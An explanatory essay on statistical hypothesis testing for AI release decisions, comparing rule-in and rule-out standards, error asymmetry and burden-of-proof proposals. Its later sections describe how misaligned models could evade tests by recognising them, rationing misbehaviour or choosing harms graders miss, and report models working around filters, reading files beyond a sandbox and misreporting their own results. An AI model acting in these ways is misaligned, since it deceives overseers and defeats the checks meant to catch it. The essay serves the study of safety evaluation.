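# Null hypotheses and error asymmetry in AI release testing

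## Release decisions as hypothesis tests

A release test is the set of tests that a developer runs on a finished AI model, plus the rule for deciding from the results whether to ship or block it. Developers check for many things, such as whether the model would help someone make a weapon. They also check for misalignment, which means that training has produced a model that pursues ends its developer did not intend. Nobody can yet observe misalignment directly, so the developer has to infer whether it is present from a limited sample of behaviour, some measurements and a good deal of judgement, and then act on that inference. Hypothesis testing is the statistical theory for decisions of this kind. In its standard form, the decision-maker chooses how rare one kind of mistake will be, and the rate of the other kind depends on how good the evidence is.

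### What the developer has to go on

Much of the evidence consists of transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did in test scenarios. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, relies most on an automated audit that covers thousands of simulated scenarios, according to its *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, gives a fuller list of checks. (A system card is the report of test results that a developer publishes with a model.) The assessors looked for lying, excuses for harmful actions, attempts to break out of the sandbox (the closed computing environment in which the model runs), and reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Besides running scenarios, they reviewed the training data, analysed pilot use inside the company and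 probed the model's internals.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes one way to measure a model's internal states. An investigator with tools for reading those states goes through each audit transcript, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 for a given state. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect the state to a concrete choice the model made. For evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, 43% of the Claude Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5.

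OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment evaluations by two outside auditors, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. It also includes the company's own tests, one of which checks whether the model leaves alone a honeypot, a temptation the testers have planted. Some outside testing does not address misalignment. METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 for capability testing before release. It studied how much the model might speed up AI research and did not attempt to assess its alignment.

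The evidence for a release decision is usually mixed. For Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found through internal monitoring that the model sometimes worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions and always in the service of the user's task. An outside partner saw the model read files beyond its sandbox, which the internal evaluations had missed. Anthropic acknowledged that its audit had limited coverage of very long tasks and multi-agent scenarios. It judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be "low rather than very low" and released the model.

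Nearly every model does some things its developer did not want, so calling a model misaligned requires a threshold. For a release decision, a misaligned model is one disposed to pursue ends its developer did not intend, at a rate or severity that should stop release. A benign model has no such disposition, though it may still make ordinary mistakes. Rare lapses while completing a user's task would make a model misaligned only if the developer had set the threshold very low, or if the lapses were signs of something worse. Setting the threshold requires a judgement about harm, which test results cannot provide.

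In practice, developers also have more options than "ship" and "block". They can retrain the model, add safeguards or release it to a few customers first. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025), an analysis of AI regulation, gives the regulator a third option for intermediate cases, which is to wait and monitor. But the model is eventually either released or withheld, and those two options are enough to show how the mistakes trade off.

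### Null hypothesis, significance level and power

A hypothesis test starts from two claims. The null hypothesis stands unless the data count strongly enough against it, in which case the alternative hypothesis replaces it. TU Delft's textbook chapter *Model testing* gives the example of a laser distance meter. The null is that the meter is well calibrated, so its errors average out to zero. The alternative is that every reading is off by some constant amount. The tester measures a known distance several times, averages the errors, and rejects the null if the average exceeds a threshold.

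Random error will sometimes push the average past the threshold even when the meter has no offset. The tester therefore decides in advance on a maximum probability of rejecting a true null, called the significance level, and chooses the threshold to stay within it. The test's power is the probability that it rejects a false null, which for the meter is the probability of detecting a real offset.

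Power rises with more data or a larger fault, and falls with a stricter significance level. Suppose the tester sets the significance level at 5%, and the meter reads too long by half the standard deviation of a single reading. A test with four readings would detect this offset about 26% of the time, and one with 25 readings about 80% of the time. If the tester lowers the significance level to 1% to reduce false alarms, the test with 25 readings would detect the offset only about 57% of the time.

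A release test fits this scheme loosely. The null might be "this model is benign", and the quantity compared with a threshold might be the number of bad transcripts, an audit score or the weight a review committee gives the findings. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written work in academic publishing, argues that a score with a cut-off is not a valid test unless the tester also states the null, the alternatives, the significance level, the data that calibrate the score, and the population for which that calibration should hold. Calibration is the difficult requirement when testing for misalignment, because it needs models whose true dispositions are already known.

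### The two mistakes

A model is either benign or misaligned, and the developer either ships it or blocks it. That gives four outcomes, two of them mistakes.

| | The model is benign | The model is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer ships** | Correct approval | False approval |
| **The developer blocks** | False block | Correct block |

A false approval releases a misaligned model, while a false block withholds a benign one, which is a loss to the developer and to everyone who would have used it. Each error rate is calculated within one column of the table. The false approval rate is the share of misaligned models that are released under the rule, not the share of released models that are misaligned. If all of a developer's models were benign, it would never make a false approval, however poor its tests.

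Statisticians call rejecting a true null hypothesis a type I error and failing to reject a false one a type II error. The names come from the work of Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who, according to Amstat News, spoke of errors of the first and second kind. These names are awkward for release decisions because they depend on the choice of null rather than the consequence of the mistake, so swapping the null and alternative hypotheses also swaps the names of the two errors.

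The AI literature uses "type I error" both for wrongly blocking a release and for wrongly allowing one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, takes acceptable risk as the null, so a type I error holds back an acceptable model. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) considers the smaller decision of whether an automated system should release a piece of work it has generated. Its null is that the work is not fit for release, so a type I error lets bad work out. Kaivanto uses "type I" for wrongly preventing an innovation and "type II" for wrongly allowing it. If a developer says it keeps type I errors below 5%, readers therefore can't tell how many misaligned models get through unless the developer also names its null. The terms "false approval" and "false block" avoid this ambiguity because their meanings don't depend on the null.

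### Cap one error, then reduce the other

The reasoning behind most modern tests comes from Neyman and Pearson's *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933). They gave up the hope that a test could establish whether any one hypothesis is true, and looked instead for a rule of behaviour whose users would not be wrong too often over many cases. Such a rule might reject true hypotheses no more than once in a hundred times while still rejecting false ones reasonably often. The guarantee applies to the rule over many uses, not to any single decision. This is a little uncomfortable for release testing, where a developer makes fairly few decisions and each concerns a different model.

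Neyman and Pearson saw that the two errors could rarely both be eliminated, and that which one matters more depends on the circumstances. They recalled Laplace's problem of how many votes a court of judges should need to convict. Whether convicting an innocent man is worse than acquitting a guilty one depends on whether the punishment is death or a fine, and on how dangerous the released criminals are. Neyman and Pearson left that balance to the investigator, since the mathematics could only show how to control the errors once the balance had been chosen.

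In their method, the tester first caps the probability of rejecting a true null, which can always be done by shrinking the set of results that count as grounds for rejection. Many different sets meet the same cap, so the tester then picks the one with the highest power, meaning the highest probability of rejecting a false null. When there is a single null and a single alternative, the tester can find this set by ranking the possible results by how many times more probable they are under the alternative than under the null, then counting them as grounds for rejection from the top down until the cap is reached.

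One of their examples illustrates the second step with numbers. A tester has five observations with a known mean and wants to know whether their spread is larger than it should be, with false rejections capped at 1%. If the true spread is double the supposed one, the best possible test misses the difference 42% of the time. A test that uses the ordinary sample variance, ignoring the known mean, misses it 49% of the time. Both tests meet the cap, so only their miss rates show which is better. Even the better test misses often because there are only five observations.

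The asymmetry that matters for release decisions is that the tester chooses one error rate, while the other depends on the evidence. Poor evidence raises only the second. A rule can meet its cap with no evidence at all. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* points out that a system that never releases anything makes no false releases but is useless, so the study reports both the false releases and how often the system releases work. On a set of programming tasks, with false releases capped at 10%, its method made no false releases and still released work on 77% of the tasks classed as feasible. A developer could likewise avoid all false blocks by shipping every model it trains.

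Neyman and Pearson noted that the best test against one alternative need not be the best against another, which makes choosing a test harder when there are several alternatives. Misalignment includes many alternatives. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes misalignment the company knows about from misalignment it has not found, and pervasive misalignment from misalignment that depends on context. The power of a release test is therefore always relative to a particular kind of misaligned model. Tests that would readily expose a model that lies habitually might have very little power against one that misbehaves only in a rare setting.

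### Why failing to reject is not proof

Failing to reject a null hypothesis does not show that it is true. Neyman and Pearson described this outcome as accepting the hypothesis or remaining in doubt. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* similarly notes that, in cases of suspected misconduct, failing to reject the null does not prove that an author complied with the rules, nor does rejecting it prove a violation.

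The absence of failures can be strong evidence that a model is safe, but only when a bad model would probably have failed the test. Kaur compares two models on a benchmark of 520 prompts, where one produces a harmful output once in 1,000 prompts and the other half as often. The worse model has about a 59% chance of completing the benchmark without a harmful output and the better one about a 77% chance, so a clean result barely helps to distinguish them. If the harm rates were ten times higher, at one in 100 and one in 200, the same result would favour the better model by a factor of nearly 14. Kaur points out that early drug approvals relied on the absence of adverse events in small trials as a sign of safety, and that failures such as thalidomide led to the requirement that trials be large enough to detect harm.

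When evidence is inconclusive, a scientist can remain in doubt and run another experiment next year, but a developer with a finished model and a launch date usually has to decide without one. Whether the model is released then depends on which choice was set as the default.

### Rule-in and rule-out standards

A developer can default to shipping a model or to blocking it. Under a rule-in standard, the null hypothesis is that the model is benign, and the developer ships it unless testing shows that it is misaligned. Under a rule-out standard, the null is that the model is misaligned, and the developer blocks it unless testing shows that it is not misaligned beyond a set margin. The terms are used as in medicine, where a doctor rules a disease in when test results establish it and rules it out when they exclude it.

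The courtroom comparison that TU Delft uses to explain the null hypothesis fits the rule-in standard well. The model is like a defendant, presumed innocent until the evidence convinces the court otherwise. The rule-out standard is closer to the licensing of a medicine, where the company that wants to sell it has to produce the evidence. Regulators have long argued over the same choice under other names. Kaivanto contrasts permissionless innovation, which would allow new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that they will cause serious harm, with the strong form of the precautionary principle, which places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The most extreme form of that principle forbids an activity until science shows that the damage will not occur. Taken literally, as Kaivanto observes, this requires certainty, which no finite set of tests could provide.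 A rule-out standard requires only good evidence that the rate of misbehaviour is below the margin.

The choice of null hypothesis determines which error the significance level limits. If the null is that the model is benign, the significance level caps the rate of false blocks, and the power of the tests determines how many misaligned models get through. If the null is that the model is misaligned, the level caps false approvals instead, and power determines how many benign models are released. Two developers with the same transcripts and audit scores could therefore apply the same 5% level and reach opposite decisions about the same model. Judging a release rule requires knowing which error it limits and how often the other occurs.

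## Which error each release standard limits

A small calculation puts numbers on both errors under each standard.

### One flag, two decisions

Suppose a developer runs a model through 300 independent test episodes, and a judge flags each episode in which the model seems to misbehave. The judge flags a benign model in 0.1% of episodes, because of ordinary mistakes and false alarms, and a misaligned model in 1%. These rates are invented, and a real developer would have trouble estimating them. On average, a benign model gets 0.3 flags per run and a misaligned model gets three, but individual runs vary by chance.

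The chance that a benign model finishes with no flags is 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74.1%. A single flag could fall in any of the 300 episodes, so the chance of exactly one is 300 × 0.001 × 0.999²⁹⁹, or 22.2%. That leaves 3.7% for two or more. The same calculations with 0.99 and 0.01 in place of 0.999 and 0.001 give the figures for a misaligned model.

| Flags in 300 episodes | Chance if benign | Chance if misaligned | Rule-in decision | Rule-out decision |
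|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1% | 4.9% | Ship | Ship |
| One | 22.2% | 14.9% | Ship | Block |
| Two or more | 3.7% | 80.2% | Block | Block |

Both developers use a significance level of 5%. Under the rule-in standard, the null hypothesis is that the model is benign, so the developer may block at most 5% of benign models. Blocking at the first flag would stop 25.9% of them and blocking at two or more would stop 3.7%, so the developer blocks at two or more. This rule releases the 19.8% of misaligned models that get fewer than two flags.

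Under the rule-out standard, the null hypothesis is that the model is misaligned, so the 5% limit applies to the share of misaligned models that ship. Shipping models with at most one flag would let through the same 19.8% of misaligned models. Shipping only models with no flags lets through 4.9%, so the developer uses that rule. A single flag is then enough to block a benign model, and the false block rate is 25.9%.

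The two standards disagree only when a model gets exactly one flag. A benign model is about 1.5 times as likely as a misaligned one to get this result, so it hardly favours either hypothesis. The rule-in developer ships because benign models often get a flag, while the rule-out developer blocks because misaligned models quite often get only one.

Moving from the rule-in to the rule-out standard blocks the release of about 15 more of every 100 misaligned models and about 22 more of every 100 benign ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm comes from releasing a misaligned model and from blocking a benign one, which the calculation doesn't include.

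The share of shipped models that are misaligned is different from both error rates. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* treats the equivalent figure for pieces of work, the failure rate among those released, as the measure closest to the user's experience. That rate depends partly on how good the work was before checking. Similarly, if one candidate model in ten were misaligned, misaligned models would make up 2.2% of those shipped under the rule-in standard and 0.7% under the rule-out standard. If half were misaligned, the same tests and cut-offs would give 17% and 6%.

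### What the significance level leaves open

The rate of the error that the significance level does not cap depends on how many episodes the developer runs and how far apart the two flag rates are. If the rule-in developer keeps the 300 episodes and the cut-off of two flags, but the misaligned model misbehaves more openly and the judge flags 3% of its episodes, the false approval rate falls from 19.8% to 0.1%. If the judge flags only 0.3%, the false approval rate rises to 77%. The false block rate is 3.7% in all three cases, so the developer can truthfully report a 5% level in each.

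Under the rule-out standard, the false block rate depends on how often the judge flags benign models. If the judge flagged a benign model in 0.01% of episodes rather than 0.1%, the rule-out developer would wrongly block it 3% of the time instead of 26%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026), a study of how to certify language models when the judge scoring them makes mistakes, reaches the same conclusion in a more general setting. Its procedure caps the chance of certifying an unreliable model at a level the user picks, such as 5%. A very reliable model is then easier to certify than a marginal one, and certification takes fewer samples with a better judge.

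A 5% significance level can therefore protect different people. In *Noisy but Valid*, it protects whoever would rely on a bad model. In the scheme that *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* proposes for academic publishing, the null hypothesis is that an author followed the rules, so the level protects honest authors from a false flag. How strict that scheme should be depends on what a flag leads to. A loosely calibrated screen may be acceptable if a flag only moves a paper up a human reader's queue, but a journal that rejects papers based on a flag should be able to state its level and the assumptions behind it.

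A stricter significance level can make a release standard less safe. If the rule-in developer lowers the level to 1%, the cut-off rises to three flags. False blocks drop to 0.4%, but false approvals rise to 42%. The developer would then release about twice as many of its misaligned models as before, even if it announced the change as a tightening of standards.

If the rule-out developer lowers the level to 1%, it has to block every model until it runs more episodes, because a misaligned model has a 4.9% chance of producing a clean record, the best possible result. A clean record meets the 1% level only after 459 episodes. The 5% level takes 299, so the developer in the example has just enough.

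The cap also holds only if the developer assumes the right flag rate under the null hypothesis. Suppose the developer assumes 1%, but the judge misses half of a misaligned model's bad episodes, so the true rate is 0.5%. The model then has a 22% chance of a clean record, which breaks the 5% cap on false approvals, and nothing in the data would show it. A rule-out guarantee therefore depends on knowing how misaligned models behave under test, while a rule-in guarantee depends on knowing how benign models do. The behaviour of misaligned models is probably harder to learn, particularly if they can recognise a test and behave well in it.

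More episodes help under both standards. With 3,000 episodes, a benign model averages three flags and a misaligned one averages 30, and the two ranges barely overlap. At the 5% level, the rule-in developer blocks a model at seven flags or more and wrongly approves about one misaligned model in ten million. The rule-out developer ships a model with up to 20 flags and wrongly blocks fewer than one benign model in ten billion.

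The capped errors are still 3.3% for the rule-in developer's false blocks and 3.5% for the rule-out developer's false approvals, because each developer allows up to 5% and the cut-offs use most of that. With this much evidence, neither has any reason to allow so much. If both lower the level to 0.01%, they follow the same rule and ship with 11 flags or fewer and block with 12 or more. The false block rate is then 0.007% and the false approval rate 0.006%. The choice of null matters most when the tests are weak. It determined the outcome of every one-flag case when there were 300 episodes, but it no longer affects any decision here.

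Whether 3,000 episodes is a large sample depends on how rare the bad behaviour is. If both flag rates in the example were ten times lower, 3,000 episodes would give roughly the error rates that 300 gave before. Kaur calculates how many prompts a tester needs for a clean result to favour the better of two models by 100 to one, when the worse model fails twice as often. The tester needs 915 prompts if the worse model fails once in 100 prompts, 9,204 if it fails once in 1,000, and 92,097 if it fails once in 10,000. Kaur considers 915 prompts comfortably within reach of existing practice and 92,097 out of reach. A disposition that appears in one episode in 10,000 could still do a great deal of damage in a model that handles millions of conversations, so the choice of null may often matter in release tests.

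### The null, the legal burden and the default

The null hypothesis, the burden of proof and the default are different things, though people who argue about AI releases often treat them as one. The null hypothesis is part of a test and determines which way the tester decides when the data are unclear. The legal burden of proof determines who has to bring evidence and persuade the decision-maker. The default is what happens if nobody does anything, for instance because no one has tested the model or the regulator has not yet acted. The three often support the same outcome, and a cautious regulator might want them to, but a law can set one without setting the others.

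One example is the MONITOR Act, a bill before the US Congress that Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December 2026, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime for advanced models, under which a developer would need approval before releasing one. Independent verification organisations would do the testing. The bill would change the default, since an unapproved model would stay unreleased.

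A requirement for approval does not by itself determine the null, since the licence and the paperwork could look the same under either one. Suppose a verification organisation receives the results of the 300 episodes, with one flag. If it approves models unless testing shows misalignment, it approves this one, and over many such decisions it approves 19.8% of the misaligned models it reviews. If it approves models only when testing has excluded misalignment, it refuses this one.

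The reverse combination is also possible. A law might let developers release models freely unless a regulator stops them, and the regulator could decide to stop any model whose developer had not shown a low enough rate of misbehaviour. The table shows the four combinations.

| What the law provides | Test the regulator applies | If nobody acts | If the regulator sees one flag in 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
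| Release unless the regulator objects | Rule-in | Model ships | Model ships |
| Release unless the regulator objects | Rule-out | Model ships | Regulator blocks |
| No release without approval | Rule-in | Model stays back | Model ships |
| No release without approval | Rule-out | Model stays back | Regulator blocks |

The law alone determines the third column, and the test alone determines the fourth. Someone who wants fewer false approvals could therefore win the argument over licensing and still not get most of what they wanted, because of how an agency later writes its testing guidance.

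Two other proposals before Congress, the SAFE AI Act and the FRONTIER Act, raise the same issue. Like the MONITOR Act, they would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues call the FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet the government's safety standards. Which error the Act limits would depend on the wording of those standards. A short evaluation makes it easy to pass a standard such as "Evaluators found no serious misbehaviour", which is close to a rule-in test, but impossible to pass a rule-out test such as "The developer has shown that serious misbehaviour occurs in fewer than 1% of episodes".

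The burden of proof is more closely tied to the null than the default is, because whoever bears the burden normally loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Even so, a developer could formally meet the burden by reporting that a weak test found no problems. If the regulator accepts that report as sufficient, the false approval rate is still high, even though the developer supplied all the evidence.

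### Calls to move the burden

In *Reframing the burden of proof* (2023), Akash Wasil argued that developers should have to produce evidence that their models are safe. Some people working on model evaluations, he wrote, assumed that evaluators had to find evidence of danger, and that a model was safe by default if they found none. He had heard people say that companies should be free to deploy a model as long as ARC Evals, the group that later became METR, could find nothing wrong with it. Wasil thought this was a dangerous precedent. He wanted a government body, or one the government had approved, to review the developers' evidence.

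Wasil gave several reasons, and they do not all support the same change. One was that a catastrophic model would do far more harm than the good gained by having a safe one a few years or decades sooner. This supports keeping false approvals rare, by whatever means. Another was that evaluators might never have tests reliable enough to catch nearly all the dangers, especially in models with an incentive to hide them. This concern about statistical power bears directly on the choice of null hypothesis, since a rule-in standard with weak tests lets many misaligned models through. He also pointed out that developers have more money, expertise and access to their models than outside auditors do. That supports making developers gather the evidence, but it doesn't settle how a reviewer should decide once the evidence is in.

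Wasil took the US Food and Drug Administration as his model, which requires drug companies to do extensive research and get approval before they sell a drug. One reader of his post objected that the agency had often kept safe and effective medicines off the market, which is the false block problem, and preferred aviation regulation as a model. Another replied that AI regulators would face pressure from both sides, much as drug regulators do, and that hardly anyone complains that aviation is too safe.

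A more basic objection was that nobody knew what a proof of safety would look like, so a law requiring one would amount to a ban on AI development. The same critic feared that in practice developers would prove something narrow and irrelevant, or submit thousands of pages that only large companies could afford to write. Another reader suggested speaking of a "burden of evidence" rather than proof. This seems right statistically, since the rule-out test in the example requires only a result that a misaligned model would produce less than 5% of the time. But the objection still largely holds if developers cannot run tests to which a misaligned model would respond differently from a benign one.

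Later proposals took up the idea, and not all of them were about release. *Taking control* (2023), a set of policy proposals on extinction risk, would prohibit AI development above a certain amount of computing power unless the developer had affirmative evidence of safety. It criticises the responsible scaling policies adopted by some developers, which tie a company's precautions to the results of its own tests. It argues that where those policies focus on tests for dangerous capabilities, they reverse the burden of proof by letting development continue until the risks have already appeared. It also concedes that experts do not know how to show affirmative safety, even though the proposal would require developers to do so before going ahead.

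*Affirmative safety* (2024), by Wasil and colleagues, makes the requirement more specific. A developer would have to present evidence that its activities keep certain risks below thresholds set by a regulator. The evidence could be technical or concern how the company is run, including its information security, safety culture and capacity to respond to an emergency. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) divides the work similarly, with governments deciding how much risk of each kind to accept and developers making the case that they stay within those limits. It suggests that this could encourage developers to release models in phases, which would make oversight easier.

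A risk threshold makes the null hypothesis testable. No one could completely disprove "this model is unsafe", but 300 episodes without misbehavior are enough to reject "this model misbehaves in at least 1% of episodes" at the 5% level. The threshold determines which models are too dangerous to ship. The regulator would still have to choose the significance level, which is how often it is prepared to approve such a model by mistake.

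## What limits the power of a misalignment test

Under a rule-in standard, the power of the tests determines how many misaligned models ship. In the simplest case, a misaligned model misbehaves in a share *p* of test episodes, the episodes are independent, and the developer blocks the model at the first sighting. A single episode shows nothing wrong with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* episodes show nothing wrong with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The power is therefore

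1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the model misbehaves in 1% of episodes, 300 episodes give a 95% chance of observing the misbehavior at least once. This slightly overstates the test's power. The rule-in developer in the earlier example waited for a second flag, to avoid blocking benign models over false alarms, and had a power of 80%. But the formula is accurate enough to show how much each weakness in a test reduces its power.

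### Rare behaviour

The same 300 episodes have a 26% chance of exposing a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 episodes, and a 3% chance if it occurs once in 10,000. The chance depends roughly on *n* times *p*, the number of sightings the developer can expect. The chance of seeing nothing is about 5% when that number is three and 37% when it is one.

Anthropic ran about 4,100 audit sessions on Claude Mythos 5.1. If each session counts as one independent episode, a behaviour that occurs in one of every 10,000 episodes would appear at least once in about a third of audits that size. Anthropic accepts that some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of investigations to characterise well, and regards this as an inherent limitation of behavioural testing.

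OpenAI has worked with much larger samples. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) calculated the lowest rate at which an audit of ChatGPT traffic would reliably detect a new kind of misbehaviour. They assumed that the audit would notice anything that occurred at least ten times in the sample, allowed for up to ten new kinds of misbehaviour, and accepted a 5% chance of missing any of them. With about 700,000 sampled items from GPT-5.4's use, the limit was 0.00286%, or one in 35,000. A behaviour at that rate would occur 20 times in the sample on average, so fewer than ten occurrences would be very unlikely.

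The weak point is the assumption that the audit never misses a behaviour that occurs ten times in 700,000 items. The team's only evidence for this is one fairly common case, "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Their automated audit would have found this before release. They also concede that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. By the formula, the chance that it would appear is about 10%.

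A model could in principle keep its misbehaviour rare on purpose, so that it occurs a few times in a large deployment but never in a small test. Anthropic checks whether its models can do this by telling them to take a harmless action 1% of the time. Unless the prompt supplied a way to do this, none of the models took the action in 4,000 samples. For now, rare misbehaviour seems more likely to come from unusual triggers than from deliberate planning.

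### Missing scenarios and missed sightings

The calculation so far assumes that every episode could provoke the behaviour and that graders always notice it. Suppose instead that only a share *c* of the scenarios can trigger it, and that graders catch a share *s* of the bad episodes. Graders then detect the behaviour at a rate of *c* × *s* × *p*. With *p* at 1%, *c* at 20% and *s* at 80%, that rate is 0.16%, and the power of 300 episodes falls from 95% to 38%. The developer would need 1,871 episodes to restore 95% power.

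That calculation assumes that the triggering scenarios are scattered through the test suite. Suppose instead that there is a 20% chance that every scenario in the suite can trigger a given behaviour and an 80% chance that none can. The average coverage is the same, but the power with 300 episodes is only 18%. To raise it above 20%, the developer would need to add different scenarios, because running the same suite more often can't do so.

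Anthropic's list of blind spots in its own audit suggests that coverage fails in this way. Most of the sessions are in English, so the audit underweights misbehaviour that is more likely in other languages. The audit also does not look for subtle misalignment after a user has broken the model's safeguards. It only partly covers impossible tasks, which sometimes lead models to look for holes in their sandbox.

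In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that deployed behaviour depends on the model, the software around it and the setting in which people use it. In their example, two clinics use the same model. One passes each question straight to it, while the other makes it ask about medical history, medications and allergies first. The two systems answer a question about drug interactions differently, and no test of the model alone could tell them apart. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that more benchmarks of the existing kinds would not help. Their idea of alignment is broader than the one used here, since it includes whether users can check and steer the model's work, but the argument also applies to a bad disposition that appears only with certain tools or instructions.

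Graders, including human ones, can also fail. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes skimming runs that an automated grader had marked as cheating and suspecting that the grader was wrong, because the model's account of its work seemed so honest. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code by a material amount. A reviewer who overrules a correct flag lowers *s*, just as a grader that never raises one does. Williams and colleagues add that graders often need a model's written reasoning to recognise deception, and that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intent.

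### Near-duplicate tests

Developers often run several versions of one scenario. A model that behaves well in one version will probably behave well in the next, so the second run adds less information. Statisticians account for this by dividing the number of episodes by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of episodes in each group of similar scenarios and *r* is the correlation between them. With thirty groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so the 300 episodes give about as much information as 55 independent ones. Fifty-five independent episodes would have about a 42% chance of catching a behaviour that occurs in 1% of episodes.

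This is an approximation, because the adjustment applies to the precision of an estimated rate, not the chance of seeing no instances of the behaviour. The exact power depends on what causes the correlation. If about 2% of scenario groups trigger the behaviour in half their episodes and the other groups never do, the overall rate is still 1%, the correlation is 0.5, and the power is 45%. Adding new groups would increase the power, but running each scenario 100 times instead of ten would leave it at 45%, because the developer would still be drawing only 30 groups.

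Anthropic's audit ran 4,100 sessions from about 2,100 scenario descriptions, and two investigator models each ran the conversational scenarios once. If the results of sessions sharing a description had a correlation of 0.5, the audit would provide as much information as about 2,700 independent sessions. That loss is modest, but separate descriptions may also resemble one another, which would increase it.

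*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) treats low detection rates mainly as a result of weak or missing tests. It places dangerous capabilities on a single scale of severity, gives the tests a sensitivity at each point on it, and estimates an AI model's danger from the most severe capability that any test has detected. Insensitive tests therefore make AI models look safer than they are, and evaluators notice late that one has crossed a danger threshold. Better tests at the right severity would fix both problems, though this is less certain if an AI model's behaviour depends on whether it thinks it is being tested.

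### A model that behaves well when it suspects a test

If a misaligned model recognises every test and then acts exactly as a benign model would, its results follow the same distribution as a benign model's. Any rule therefore blocks the two equally often, so the test's power equals its false-alarm rate. For the rule-in developer in the earlier example, that rate was 3.7% with 300 episodes and 3.3% with 3,000.

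The rule-out developer believed that a misaligned model had a 4.9% chance of a clean record in 300 episodes, but this one has a 74% chance, the same as a benign model. With 3,000 episodes and a limit of 20 flags, it would almost always pass, and the extra data would only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

Partial recognition is less damaging if it is random. A model that recognises 90% of tests, and misbehaves at its usual 1% rate in the rest, misbehaves in 0.1% of episodes overall. Ten times as many episodes would make up for that. But a model that reasons about its situation might also behave well when it is unsure whether it is being tested.

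Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) use game theory in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* to work out when testing a model that may behave strategically is still informative. In their example, a company runs a coding assistant through 1,000 tests and, if it sees no bad behaviour, deploys it for 10,000 uses. A misaligned assistant's goal is to insert security vulnerabilities into the code it writes. The company initially thinks there is a 50% chance the assistant is misaligned.

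If a misaligned assistant can tell tests from real use, it will behave well until deployment, so passing the tests gives the company no evidence about whether it is aligned. In a naive analysis, the assistant instead has a fixed 1% chance of misbehaving on any task, so passing all 1,000 tests lowers the odds of misalignment to less than one in 20,000.

The most favourable case for the company is one in which the assistant can't tell them apart. It also can't remember earlier tasks, so it has to choose one probability of misbehaving, *p*, for tests and real use alike. It gets a payoff of 1 for each deployed use in which it misbehaves, *u* for each in which it behaves, and nothing if the company doesn't deploy it. It therefore chooses *p* to maximise

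(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ × [*p* + (1 − *p*)*u*] × 10,000

The first factor is the model's chance of passing every test, and the rest is what it gains afterwards if it passes. If it gains nothing from good behaviour in deployment (*u* = 0), its best strategy is to misbehave in about one in 1,000 tasks. It then has a 37% chance of passing, and if it passes, it inserts about ten vulnerabilities.

By the same formula, with 2,000 tests the assistant's best choice is to misbehave about once in 2,000 tasks. It still has a 37% chance of passing, but it inserts only about five vulnerabilities. Adding more tests leaves the detection rate at 63% but keeps reducing the harm from an undetected model. If the assistant places even a small value on being deployed and behaving well (with 1,000 tests, any *u* above about 0.001), it never misbehaves, so the test's power is very low but hardly matters. *Friend or Foe*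 (2025), a paper on delegating decisions to an AI that may be misaligned, summarises a similar result from 2024: with enough tests that the AI can't distinguish from real tasks, misaligned systems either slip up eventually or behave well to avoid detection.

More realistically, the assistant can sometimes tell whether a task is a test. Kovařík and colleagues suppose that each task either reveals this for certain or gives no clue. If real use often contains a sign that no test could, the assistant can misbehave only when it sees that sign. More tests would never catch it, because it behaves well in every test and every ambiguous task. If 5% of the 10,000 real uses contained the sign, the assistant could pass every test and then misbehave 500 times.

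If a misaligned assistant can recognize many tests as tests but can rarely tell that real use is real, its best opportunity to misbehave is in tasks that could be either. It misbehaves in those tasks, and because some of them are tests, running more tests can catch it. So a developer who wants to rely on testing has to ask what real use contains that the tests lack, as well as whether the tests look artificial.

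Kovařík and colleagues add a third option to this model, in which the assistant does some harm that the company can't distinguish from good behaviour. A misaligned assistant would always prefer this to behaving well. A strategic assistant would choose harms that graders tend to miss, so the share *s* of bad episodes that graders catch might be lower for it than for a careless one.

These are toy models, and their makers warn against reading them too literally. For example, even a very large test set may not make the harm as small as one likes, because a real AI model may sometimes be certain that it is in deployment.

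### Evaluation awareness in current models

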